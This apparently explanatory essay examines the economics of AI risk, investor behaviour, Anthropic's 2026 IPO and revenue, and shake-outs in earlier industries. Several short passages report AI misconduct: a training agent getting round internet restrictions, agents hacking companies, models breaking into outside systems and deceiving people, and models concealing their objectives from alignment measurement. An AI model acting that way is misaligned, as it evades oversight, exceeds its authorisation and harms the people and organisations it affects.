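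Amodei wants to address the problem of rivals by negotiating with them, and he wants the US to seek agreement with China on AI safety. The first reactions were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller measure than an agreement to slow down.

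### Do the benefits justify the gamble?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes a partly personal case for AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a delay would mean more deaths as well as lost profits. Most people would accept some risk for such benefits. It is harder to decide how much risk to accept, and others besides the people who decide would suffer if things went wrong.

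In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, each person owns property worth $100,000. One of them also owns a machine that has a 95% chance of earning her $1 million and a 5% chance of destroying all the property in town, including her own. Her expected gain is 0.95 × $1 million, or $950,000, and her expected loss is 0.05 × $100,000, or $5,000, so on average she comes out $945,000 ahead. The town as a whole has the same expected gain, but its expected loss is 0.05 × $100 million, or $5 million, so on average it loses $4.05 million. The owner would profit on average even if the chance of disaster were 90%, but the town should refuse if it were above about 1%. Economists call the cost to her neighbours an *externality*, because it falls on people who had no part in the decision.

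If the disaster would kill everyone, the owner's fear for her own life makes her more careful, but not nearly careful enough for her neighbours. If she and her neighbours each value their own life at $10 million, she should accept a risk of at most about 9%, but the town should accept only about 0.01%.

Others can also share in the gains. If the machine saved her neighbours $20 million in total, the town's expected gain in the first example would be 0.95 × $21 million, or about $20 million. That far exceeds the expected loss of $5 million, so the town should want her to run it. The neighbours therefore can't infer from an owner's eagerness whether the gamble is good for them. Amodei has acknowledged how strong the temptation is, describing the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap" in a January 2026 essay, according to Quartz.

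OpenAI once tried to limit this temptation by contract. When it began taking money from investors in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI also warned investors that they might lose everything and that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Its reason was that nobody could know what role money would play in a world with AGI.

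The cap would have spread the gains from a very large success more widely, but it would have done little to make investors cautious. Even if the town capped the machine owner's gain at $100,000, she would still profit on average at any risk of disaster below 50%. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and gave its investors ordinary shares. Altman said the cap had made sense when it looked as though one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. Competition had thus weakened one of the few limits on what an owner could gain.

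### How much risk would a rational society accept?

The economist Charles Jones removes the conflict between owners and everyone else. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asks what a whole society should do if all its members share both the gains and the danger. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year. It also has a *hazard rate* of 1%, which means that each year there is a 1% chance of extinction, given that it has not happened yet. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep what it has gained. It should carry on as long as

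growth rate / hazard rate > value of a year of life / consumption in a year

The left side is 10%/1%, or 10. Jones sets the right side at about 6 for the United States today, meaning that people value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. Since 10 is more than 6, society should start. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the right side rises. Society should stop when it reaches 10.

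The result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much to them as the last, they should use AI for 40 years, by which time they consume about 55 times as much and have accepted about a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a total risk of about 4%. If the hazard rate were 2%, the left side would be only 5, and they should never start in either case.

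Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives, because they are then risking years of life to gain more years of life. Someone who expects to live another 40 years, and would live another 80 if AI cured most diseases, gains years on average as long as the chance that AI kills them is below 50%. This supports Amodei's emphasis on medicine, but the calculation includes only people who are already alive. A society that also cared about future generations would accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent them from being born.

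Society may also do better to delay AI than to use it now or never. Someone with a 1% chance of dying each year would have roughly a 2% chance of dying during a two-year wait for AI's cures. If the delay cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, waiting would be the better choice even for someone who cares only about themselves. Amodei now makes a similar case. He thinks an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the safety of such weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

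### Backers who fear the technology, and backers who do not

Tallinn became worried about AI in 2009, after a four-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and began to invest in the companies he feared. He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. He told Semafor that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". He also wanted to be present and talk to the people in charge, he said in an interview quoted in CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. He did not join Anthropic's board, but argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher he trusted.

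He had doubts even then. He was glad a safety-focused company existed, but called it "proliferation" because another competitor could speed up the race. By 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed". Anthropic and the other companies he had funded had not signed the letter calling for a pause from the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded. He still thought Anthropic was the most careful of them, but was not sure anyone should be doing such work. In 2026 he told Hsu that he had less say in Anthropic as the company grew. He had no direct part in its decision to hold back Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely.

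Another weakness of displacing careless money is that an investor who loses a place in one funding round can usually put the same money into a rival, so the total amount of careless money may hardly change. Tallinn has made the reverse point in his own defence, arguing that well-known founders have no trouble finding money, so Anthropic would have existed without him. If that is true, his investment did little harm but also did little to make the company possible. It could still give him influence, which faded, and money to give away.

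NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* cites a CNBC report that Tallinn had not expected Anthropic to be profitable. According to CzechCrunch, Forbes estimates that he invested about $60 million and that his stake was worth $15.6 billion at the public offering price, or 260 times as much. Tallinn describes his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. A practical flaw in this policy is that early shareholders are not allowed to sell their shares for the first months after the offering, so if a catastrophe came quickly, much of the money would arrive too late.

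Wei Dai, a computer scientist who shares many of Tallinn's fears, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or do something he thought increased the risk. He also worried that owning a stake would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn accepts that signalling approval was a real drawback of investing, but a world in which he had declined doesn't seem obviously better to him.

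Investors who think the danger is exaggerated don't need these arguments. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the fear of AI deciding to kill people is a category error, because AI is software that people own and control and has no evolved drive to survive or compete. This disagreement is more about facts than ethics. If the chance of disaster in the town were zero, its people would have no reason to object to the machine. But AI systems that hack other companies without being told to weaken Andreessen's argument, because they can do damage without any drive to survive.

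Some of these investors also think the warnings do harm. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the venture capitalist David Sacks had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. In response to the charge that his warnings had turned the public against AI, Amodei blamed "a crisis of trust" in the industry.

Investors who see little danger will generally pay more for a share than those who see a lot, because they expect its profits to last longer. They therefore tend to own more of the AI companies. A worried investor who stays out makes this imbalance slightly worse, which is the best argument for Tallinn's approach. The imbalance also means that worried shareholders will probably lose any vote on slowing down.

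### What the companies did in 2026

Founders who believe their own arguments should sometimes give up money or speed for safety. But in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models improve, and dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0 of the policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change fits the argument that careful companies should lead, since a pause might hand the lead to a careless one. But it also removes the promise when competition is closest and companies are most tempted to cut corners.

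Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result. Tallinn saw the delay as a hopeful sign, because one company's restraint might relieve the pressure on the others.

In July, staff at several AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of rushing ahead. Alberto notes that his resignation helped bring safety concerns into the mainstream, but it doesn't show whether the companies could have done more good by slowing down unilaterally.

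That month OpenAI paused training of its own most capable models after an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access. Reuters reported that it also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Giving up a planned product is a sacrifice, but OpenAI acted after finding faults that might also have embarrassed it in front of customers. Its decision is therefore only moderate evidence that it would slow down for a danger customers could not see.

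Anthropic's next delay is a better test, because no accident prompted it. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also promised that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model to research ways to make future models more capable.

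Tech Trenches is sceptical, because nobody outside the company could see the original date or check the new one. Anthropic's prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The company also kept releasing products, including new models in September and ten days before the flotation. UA.News adds that smaller research projects continued during the delay and made up for some of the lost time. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

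On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and they asked every leading company to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches points out that they set no numerical limit and named nobody to enforce one.

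Amodei writes that people should not rely entirely on big technology companies to regulate themselves. He wants Congress to make every leading AI company wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to help build the next. Under such a law, a company that waited would no longer fall behind its American rivals. The law would not bind companies in China, so founders could still cite Chinese competition as a reason to hurry.

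## Have warnings and accidents cost AI companies money so far?

Founders would need less self-restraint if dangerous products lost them money. Customers might leave after an accident, and investors might pay less for a company that warns of extinction. Both possibilities were tested in 2026, when AI systems caused a series of well-publicised accidents and Anthropic sold shares to the public while describing the danger at length. So far, the companies have lost little measurable money from the accidents and warnings, and their most visible losses came from being cautious.

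### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must publish a prospectus describing its business, accounts and risks. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent a confidential draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it published the prospectus on October 26. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of its 335 pages deal with risks. Many are routine, such as losing key staff or running short of computing power. But Anthropic also warns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.

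Some details in Anthropic's S-1 are more alarming than its mention of human extinction. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and research, including its safety research. Anthropic admits that misaligned models could undermine that work. It adds that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline".

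Anthropic still played the danger down, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem because it wants to look as much like a normal company as possible. Amodei has been blunter elsewhere, and Nolan notes that he has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

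### Why the length of the list means little

US securities rules require a company to describe the material factors that make its shares risky, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The company doesn't have to estimate how likely each harm is, but if it leaves out something material and the shares fall, people who bought them can sue. A company that gave the warning can defend itself much more easily, so its lawyers have good reason to include remote dangers and little reason to cut them.

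Two AI companies would both have to warn investors about a catastrophe even if the directors of one privately put the chance at 1% and the directors of the other put it at 30%, and their lawyers might write the same paragraph. That paragraph would also be about the risk to shareholders' money. Anthropic warns, for example, that a serious accident involving *any* company's advanced AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, which "could adversely affect our business".

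SpaceX, which sells AI as well as rocket launches, devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its prospectus to risks when it went public in June. That is at most 15%, compared with 28% of Anthropic's prospectus. The gap may partly reflect real differences in danger, but it also depends on how the lawyers write and how many unfamiliar legal problems each business faces. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. A draft of Anthropic's prospectus that leaked about a month before publication had 80 pages of risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. The published version has 93, an increase of a sixth that presumably doesn't reflect a matching increase in danger.

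### The flotation

Investors had the chance to read the warnings and still wanted the shares. Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that orders came to nearly seven times the number of shares available, and that the company raised the price to $83. Anthropic and its seven co-founders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it had promised but not yet issued.

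Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 at $111.50, a valuation of about $2 trillion according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. They ended the first day at just over $97, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. They traded around $86 the next day and closed at $81.91 on November 24, below the IPO price. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*, a computer-written market report, gives a price of $126 on December 4, or about $2.3 trillion on the same count of shares. Someone who bought at the opening price had lost more than a quarter of their money by November 24 but was 13% ahead ten days later.

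Analysts attributed the fall mainly to financial worries, rather than to a delayed reaction to the 93 pages of risks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* quotes investors who doubted that spending on AI would pay off, or thought that Anthropic had sold too many shares at once. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* also cites sales by insiders and competition from cheaper models that anyone can download. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* mentions public scrutiny of AI safety, but well after these financial worries. Early falls are also common. Facebook's shares dropped below their offer price on the second day of trading in 2012, and SpaceX's did so after 22 trading days, though its list of risks was shorter than Anthropic's.

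Since the flotation, investors have had one clear chance to react to a safety decision. On November 30, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, the shares rose 15.9%. Other news could explain the rise, so it doesn't show that investors like delays. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* reports that on the same day an analyst estimated Anthropic's revenue was approaching $89 billion a year, and that the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its main indexes, which would lead funds that track them to buy the shares. AI shares in general were also recovering. MarketBeat's software classed the delay as bad news for the shares, although an alert earlier that day, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*, had classed it as neutral. To isolate the effect of such announcements, an economist would subtract the movement of similar shares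 and average over many cases, but there has been only one so far.

A dangerous ability can even count in a company's favour. In early December, Anthropic's work on weaknesses in encryption drew attention to what its models could do to the codes that protect bank accounts and state secrets. MarketBeat listed this as good news for the shares because governments and businesses might buy Anthropic's help with security. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that the shares reached a record on December 3, when US agencies were reassuring people that recent advances did not immediately threaten existing systems.

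### Revenue in a year of accidents

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when most of the accidents happened, so any financial damage has to be judged from their revenue and private valuations. The most reliable figure is Anthropic's annual revenue, which rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.58 billion in 2025. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* takes it from the company's prospectus, and a US prospectus must contain audited accounts for full years. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) quotes several figures for parts of a year, which companies may leave unaudited and usually do. Run rates, which Hindustan Times gives for both companies, are less reliable still, and many reach the press through unnamed sources. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* relays a Reuters report of some investors' valuation of Anthropic for October.

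| 2026 | Accidents, pauses and disputes | Reported revenue or valuation | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The US government orders its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models | Anthropic valued at $380 billion | Private funding round (Hindustan Times) |
| April to June | Anthropic suspends access to two models for several weeks | Anthropic valued at $965 billion in May; revenue of $11.56 billion in the quarter | Private funding round; prospectus, unaudited (Kahawatungu) |
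| July and August | OpenAI's agents hack another company; Anthropic finds that its own models broke into outside systems during tests | Run rates of $65 billion for Anthropic and about $40 billion for OpenAI | Press reports, unnamed sources (Hindustan Times) |
| September | OpenAI pauses training, shelves a model and puts off its flotation | Anthropic's revenue $16.8 billion in the quarter; OpenAI's run rate near $50 billion | Bloomberg report, unaudited (thezvi); FutureSearch's estimate |
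| October | Anthropic publishes its warnings | Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week | Unnamed investors (24 Chasa) |
| November | Anthropic floats and delays its next model | Anthropic valued at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price | Price paid by investors (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) |

Anthropic was worth about four times as much in November as in February, so the year's accidents did not ruin it. But its growth slowed in the third quarter, when most of them came to light. Revenue rose by about $5.2 billion from the second quarter to the third, after rising by about $6.8 billion from the first to the second. Someone could cite that slowdown as evidence that customers buy less from AI companies after accidents.

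Other factors explain it better. In thezvi's account, customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, its Fable model had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Some people also blamed the summer, when businesses may use less AI. Customers worried about danger would have had little reason to move to OpenAI, whose agents had caused the most notorious accident of the year. Yet OpenAI's run rate seems to have risen from about $40 billion to about $50 billion over roughly the same months, although the two numbers come from different sources.

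Anthropic's loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 is not evidence that warnings or accidents cost it money either. According to Kahawatungu, $72.4 billion of the loss came from financing such as convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules made the company record the increase as a loss. Most of the loss therefore reflects investors' enthusiasm, although Business Today blames the cost of computing. Anthropic's operations made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

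### Does safety sell?

Amodei has told Fortune that safety sells, because businesses want models they can control. Anthropic's sales fit the claim. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900. Customers it already had a year earlier increased their spending about ninefold. Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* reports that these large customers now include more than half of the Fortune 500. Anthropic talked about the dangers of AI throughout this period, evidently without driving them away.

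It is harder to show that safety attracted Anthropic's customers. The Los Angeles Times credits much of the company's growth to Claude Code, a programming tool that customers may buy without caring about Anthropic's views on extinction. The third quarter offers a rough test of the two explanations. Anthropic still had a reputation for caution, though its own models' break-ins had dented it somewhat, but some customers now preferred rivals' products, and its growth slowed. thezvi expects growth to speed up again because of Opus 5.5, the stronger model Anthropic released in September. If that happens, model quality will look more important than the company's reputation.

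Amodei's claim is most convincing for safety that a customer can use. If an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of making a mistake that costs a bank $5 million, the bank should be willing to pay up to $50,000 more a year for an agent that never makes that mistake. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, is quoted in the Los Angeles Times as thinking that investors should worry about misbehaving models because misbehaviour could limit how far the companies can grow.

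The bank has almost no reason, however, to pay for preventing a catastrophe, because almost all of the benefit would go to people other than the bank and its customers. If a catastrophe would cost the world a year's output, about $110 trillion, then lowering its probability by one in a million is worth $110 million to humanity as a whole, but little more than a cent to the average person.

Amodei's record supports this distinction. When a critic questioned Anthropic's commitment to safety in October, Amodei replied with a list that included very strict filters on biology questions, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that these choices cost the company a substantial amount, which implies that customers were not willing to pay enough to cover them.

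### Contracts, insurers and courts

In the best-documented case of a lost customer, which also began with a refusal, the US government punished Anthropic for putting too many limits on its models. Anthropic would not let the military use them for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump announced that he had ordered every federal agency to give up Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the department claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic's models. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. It warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers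 to delay or cancel purchases.

Regulation has also cost sales. In June, during a dispute with the government over an export control, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most capable models, for several weeks. It restored access in early July after reworking the models' safeguards and agreeing to work more closely with the government on testing. The suspension may explain part of the slower third quarter, though probably a small part.

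Insurers have reacted most strongly to the danger itself. In April, The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) argues that these exclusions matter more than most AI laws, because many businesses effectively cannot take on activities they are unable to insure. Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may be too small to cover a catastrophic accident.

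Insurers have a stronger reason than shareholders to worry about rare disasters. An insurer earns a fixed premium however well an AI company does and may owe a vast sum if something goes wrong, while shareholders keep the gains from growth and have limited liability. The two groups could therefore behave differently even if they agreed completely about the danger. Insurers may have added the exclusions because they have few past claims to learn from and don't know what to charge, so the exclusions don't show that they think a catastrophe is likely. Semafor compares AI with cyberattacks, which insurers priced badly in the 2010s and now cover at higher premiums and with narrower terms. The exclusions have not noticeably slowed sales, since the number of large Anthropic customers multiplied both before and after the exclusions took effect.

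The largest legal bill was unrelated to accidents: Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. That was about a third of its 2025 revenue, but at its rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the company takes in that much in about eight days.

OpenAI's postponed flotation could be the largest cost. Altman says the company delayed it to deal with safety concerns. Judging by Anthropic's sale, OpenAI gave up the chance to raise something like $100 billion in 2026. If his explanation is right, the cost came from the managers' own decision and not from investors refusing to buy. Altman told Semafor in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. But AI shares were already falling that autumn, and a company with heavy losses might have waited for a better price whatever its safety record. The cost may also be small if OpenAI sells its shares for more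 in 2027.

### Why the test is weak

Rapid growth can hide large losses of revenue. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the accidents and disputes drove away a tenth of the business it would otherwise have had, its revenue without them would have been about $36.9 billion. They would then have cost it $3.7 billion, or roughly 80% of its 2025 revenue, and outsiders would still have seen one of the fastest-growing companies in history. Nobody can observe what revenue would have been without the accidents, so the figures rule out a collapse in demand but not a cost of several billion dollars.

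Customers also had few alternatives. A business that left OpenAI after the July hack could go to Anthropic, which soon disclosed break-ins of its own. Models that companies can download for free and run themselves are cheaper but not obviously safer. A business that has built its software around one of the best models may also expect to lose more by switching than from an accident. When all the leading AI companies have similar accidents, customers can punish them only by doing without the best AI.

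The share price is even harder to interpret. On the day Anthropic floated, the main US share indexes were at seven-month lows because of doubts about AI. Jensen Huang, who had recently left as Nvidia's chief executive, returned on November 23, which sent its shares up 31% in a day. Swings that large would hide a reaction of a few percentage points to a safety warning. Most of the warnings also weren't new. Amodei's essays and his staff's public statements had described the danger for years, so a buyer who took it seriously would have lowered their offer before the prospectus came out.

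Some costs may come later. The Korea Times reports that AI arguably helped the Democrats win control of Congress in the November elections, partly through opposition to data centres, and new members could pass stricter laws in 2027. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei in October to warn that the flotation could bring risk into the financial system.

Finally, the accidents did much less harm than people fear AI could do. AI systems broke into companies and government websites, deceived people and invented false identities, mostly during tests, and customers could keep using the same models afterward. Buyers and investors have not yet faced an AI accident that killed thousands of people, so their calm in 2026 is poor evidence of how they would respond to one.

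## Which companies won earlier technological revolutions?

Strong demand for AI does not guarantee that any particular AI company will last. In several earlier industries, most companies failed while sales of the product were still growing quickly. Economists call it a *shake-out* when most companies in a young industry fail or sell themselves and a few remain. Famous winners such as Ford are little help in judging an investor's odds, which also depend on the losing companies that hardly anybody remembers.

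### Hundreds of car makers and three winners

The American car industry has one of the most complete counts. *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper, 2001) traces the origins of all 725 companies that sold cars to the American public between 1895 and 1966. Entry peaked in 1907, when 82 companies started, and in 1909 the country had 272 car makers. By 1941 it had nine, although the market had grown strongly for most of that time. An investor who picked one of the 272 at random in 1909 had at best about a one in 30 chance of picking one of the nine. About 6% of the 725 companies left the industry by merging with or selling themselves to another car maker, so their owners may have got something back.

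Ford and General Motors made 38% of American cars in 1911 and over 60% in the 1920s. After 1930, they and Chrysler made more than 80%. It helped to enter the industry early, but not to be first. All three companies grew mainly out of companies that started between 1901 and 1904, and none of the 69 companies that entered before 1901 became the core of any of them.

The advantage of starting early took time to appear. Car makers from every period failed at similar rates until they were about seven years old. By the age of 15, a company that had started before 1905 was 76% less likely to close in a given year than one that had started after 1909. These figures allow for differences in the founders' experience, so they don't merely show that better founders started earlier.

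Klepper explains the advantage with a model in which a company's yearly profit is

(p − c + s) × q − r − m

Here p is the price of a car, and c is what a car costs to make with methods that every company already knows. The company sells q cars and spends m on expanding and r on research, which saves it s per car. Rivals copy every improvement after a year. Suppose research costing $1 million would save $10 a car. A company that sells 200,000 cars saves $2 million and gains $1 million overall. A company that sells 20,000 saves only $200,000, so it does better to skip the research. At first the large companies can't expand fast enough to serve everybody, which leaves room for newcomers. But as the large companies grow, they soon push the price down until small ones can no longer make a profit.

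In this model, a few companies take over even though nobody can keep an invention secret for more than a year, so easy copying doesn't guarantee many competitors. The winners' profits can still fall. The leading car makers earned extremely high returns on their investment at first, but these declined as the industry matured.

Founders' experience also mattered. Nearly half of the 725 companies had founders with little relevant experience, many of them investors who hired others to run the business. These companies were more likely to fail at every age than those with experienced founders, and in the Detroit area none of them lasted more than ten years. The better car makers usually came from related trades, such as carriages and engines, or were *spin-offs*, companies whose founders had worked for an existing car maker.

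Four early Detroit companies, Olds, Cadillac, Buick and Ford, were especially good training grounds for founders. Their former employees founded 22 car companies, which led to 19 more. These 41 companies included ten of the next twelve Detroit entrants to become leading producers. Spin-offs from mediocre companies had no such advantage. A later study, *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital* (Klepper, 2007), argues that employees often leave to found a rival because they disagree with their bosses, much as Amodei and his colleagues did when they left OpenAI.

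*Scaling Production* disputes this history. It argues that Detroit already led the industry by 1903, which leaves little time for spin-offs to have caused its rise. In its account, Detroit's companies won by working out how to manufacture something as complex as a car. The two accounts may overlap, since a founder trained at Olds or Ford would have learned about manufacturing there. Either way, an investor would have done better looking for companies that could make cars well in large numbers than looking for the cleverest inventors.

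### The same pattern in tyres and television sets

Cars were an extreme case, but other industries in the United States also had sharp shake-outs. *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) compares cars with tyres, television sets and penicillin. The table gives figures for cars, tyres and television sets. The tyre figures come from *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation* (Buenstorf and Klepper), and the television figures from *The Geography of Organizational Knowledge* (Klepper, 2003).

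| US industry | Most makers at one time | Makers left later | Share of the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 272 in 1909 | 9 in 1941 | Three companies had over 80% after 1930 |
| Tyres | 278 in 1922 | 49 in 1950 | Four companies had 79% in 1931 |
| Television sets | 105 in 1949 | About 30 at the end of the 1960s, 3 in 1989 | Two companies had 48.5% of colour set sales in 1969 |

The tyre industry attracted the most newcomers just before the number of manufacturers fell. Between 1917 and 1922, 249 companies started making tyres, and more than half of them lasted less than five years. By 1929 only 122 manufacturers remained, although output kept growing. Buenstorf and Klepper attribute the decline to the cord tyre, a longer-lasting design that took over the market in a few years and favoured companies that could afford the research. In *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, Jovanovic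 and MacDonald instead attribute it to the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine invented in 1916. Companies had to adopt it or leave the industry. In both explanations, a technical advance helped the industry as a whole but ruined many of the companies in it.

The makers of television sets soon produced more than they could sell. Fortune's *TV's Time of Trouble* (1951) reported two million unsold sets that April. Television Digest's *Is There a Place for Small TV Maker?* (1956) reported a prediction by Motorola's president that only six or eight leading makers would survive. Most of the American companies that survived the first shake-out later lost to foreign competitors, so an investor who had correctly picked the winners of the 1950s could still have ended up holding shares in a failing company.

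Lasers are a partial exception. The number of American laser makers rose for about 35 years, perhaps because customers needed different kinds of lasers and no company could serve them all. The number then halved within ten years. Many AI companies might also survive for a long time if AI remains divided into separate markets, such as medicine and law, but if one general model can serve all of those markets, the shake-out could be as severe as the one in cars.

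### When do established companies survive?

Klepper (2002), in *The capabilities of new firms and the evolution of the US automobile*, notes that established companies moving into a new industry typically outperform new ones, although in some industries start-ups later displace them. For example, Klepper counts 265 American radio makers when the television industry began, and Klepper and Simons (2000), in *Dominance by birthright*, found that former radio makers came to dominate it. They had to solve much the same problems as before, and they already had factories and dealers. Cars posed newer problems, so spin-offs from the best car makers could match companies that had come from carriages or bicycles.

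Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson's *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986) draws a similar distinction, between advances that build on what existing companies know and advances that make that knowledge obsolete. In the American cement, airline and minicomputer industries, existing companies introduced most of the first kind and newcomers most of the second. The two kinds are easier to tell apart in hindsight. A search company in 2022, for example, could reasonably have thought that AI would make its data centres and engineers more valuable, or that it would make its main product unnecessary.

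Clayton Christensen argued that good companies can fail even when they have all the skills they need. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he followed makers of computer disk drives as the standard size shrank from 14 inches to 8, 5.25 and 3.5. The established companies were good at improving their existing drives, but their best customers, who made large computers, didn't want the smaller drives because they held less data. Start-ups sold the smaller drives to makers of smaller computers, improved the drives and then took the larger market too. Two-thirds of the companies that made 14-inch drives never introduced an 8-inch one, and eventually all the 14-inch makers left the industry.

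Later critics doubt that this happens often. In a 2014 *New Yorker* article, the historian Jill Lepore pointed out that Seagate, one of Christensen's examples of a company caught out by smaller drives, was the largest disk-drive company in the year his book appeared. In a 2015 study, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of Christensen's examples, and only 9% fitted all four parts of his theory. Mitsuru Igami's *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017) gives the idea some support. In his statistical model of the disk-drive industry, established companies lagged behind newcomers in adopting new technology, and at least 57% of the gap arose because new drives would take sales from their old ones. An investor might therefore ask whether a new product would replace something that an established company already sells at a profit.

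### Why inventors often lose to imitators

Even a company that invents the right product may earn little from it. The British company EMI, best known for the Beatles' records, launched the CT scanner in 1972, and EMI engineer Godfrey Hounsfield later won a Nobel Prize for it. According to Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, EMI entered the American market in 1973, lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth.

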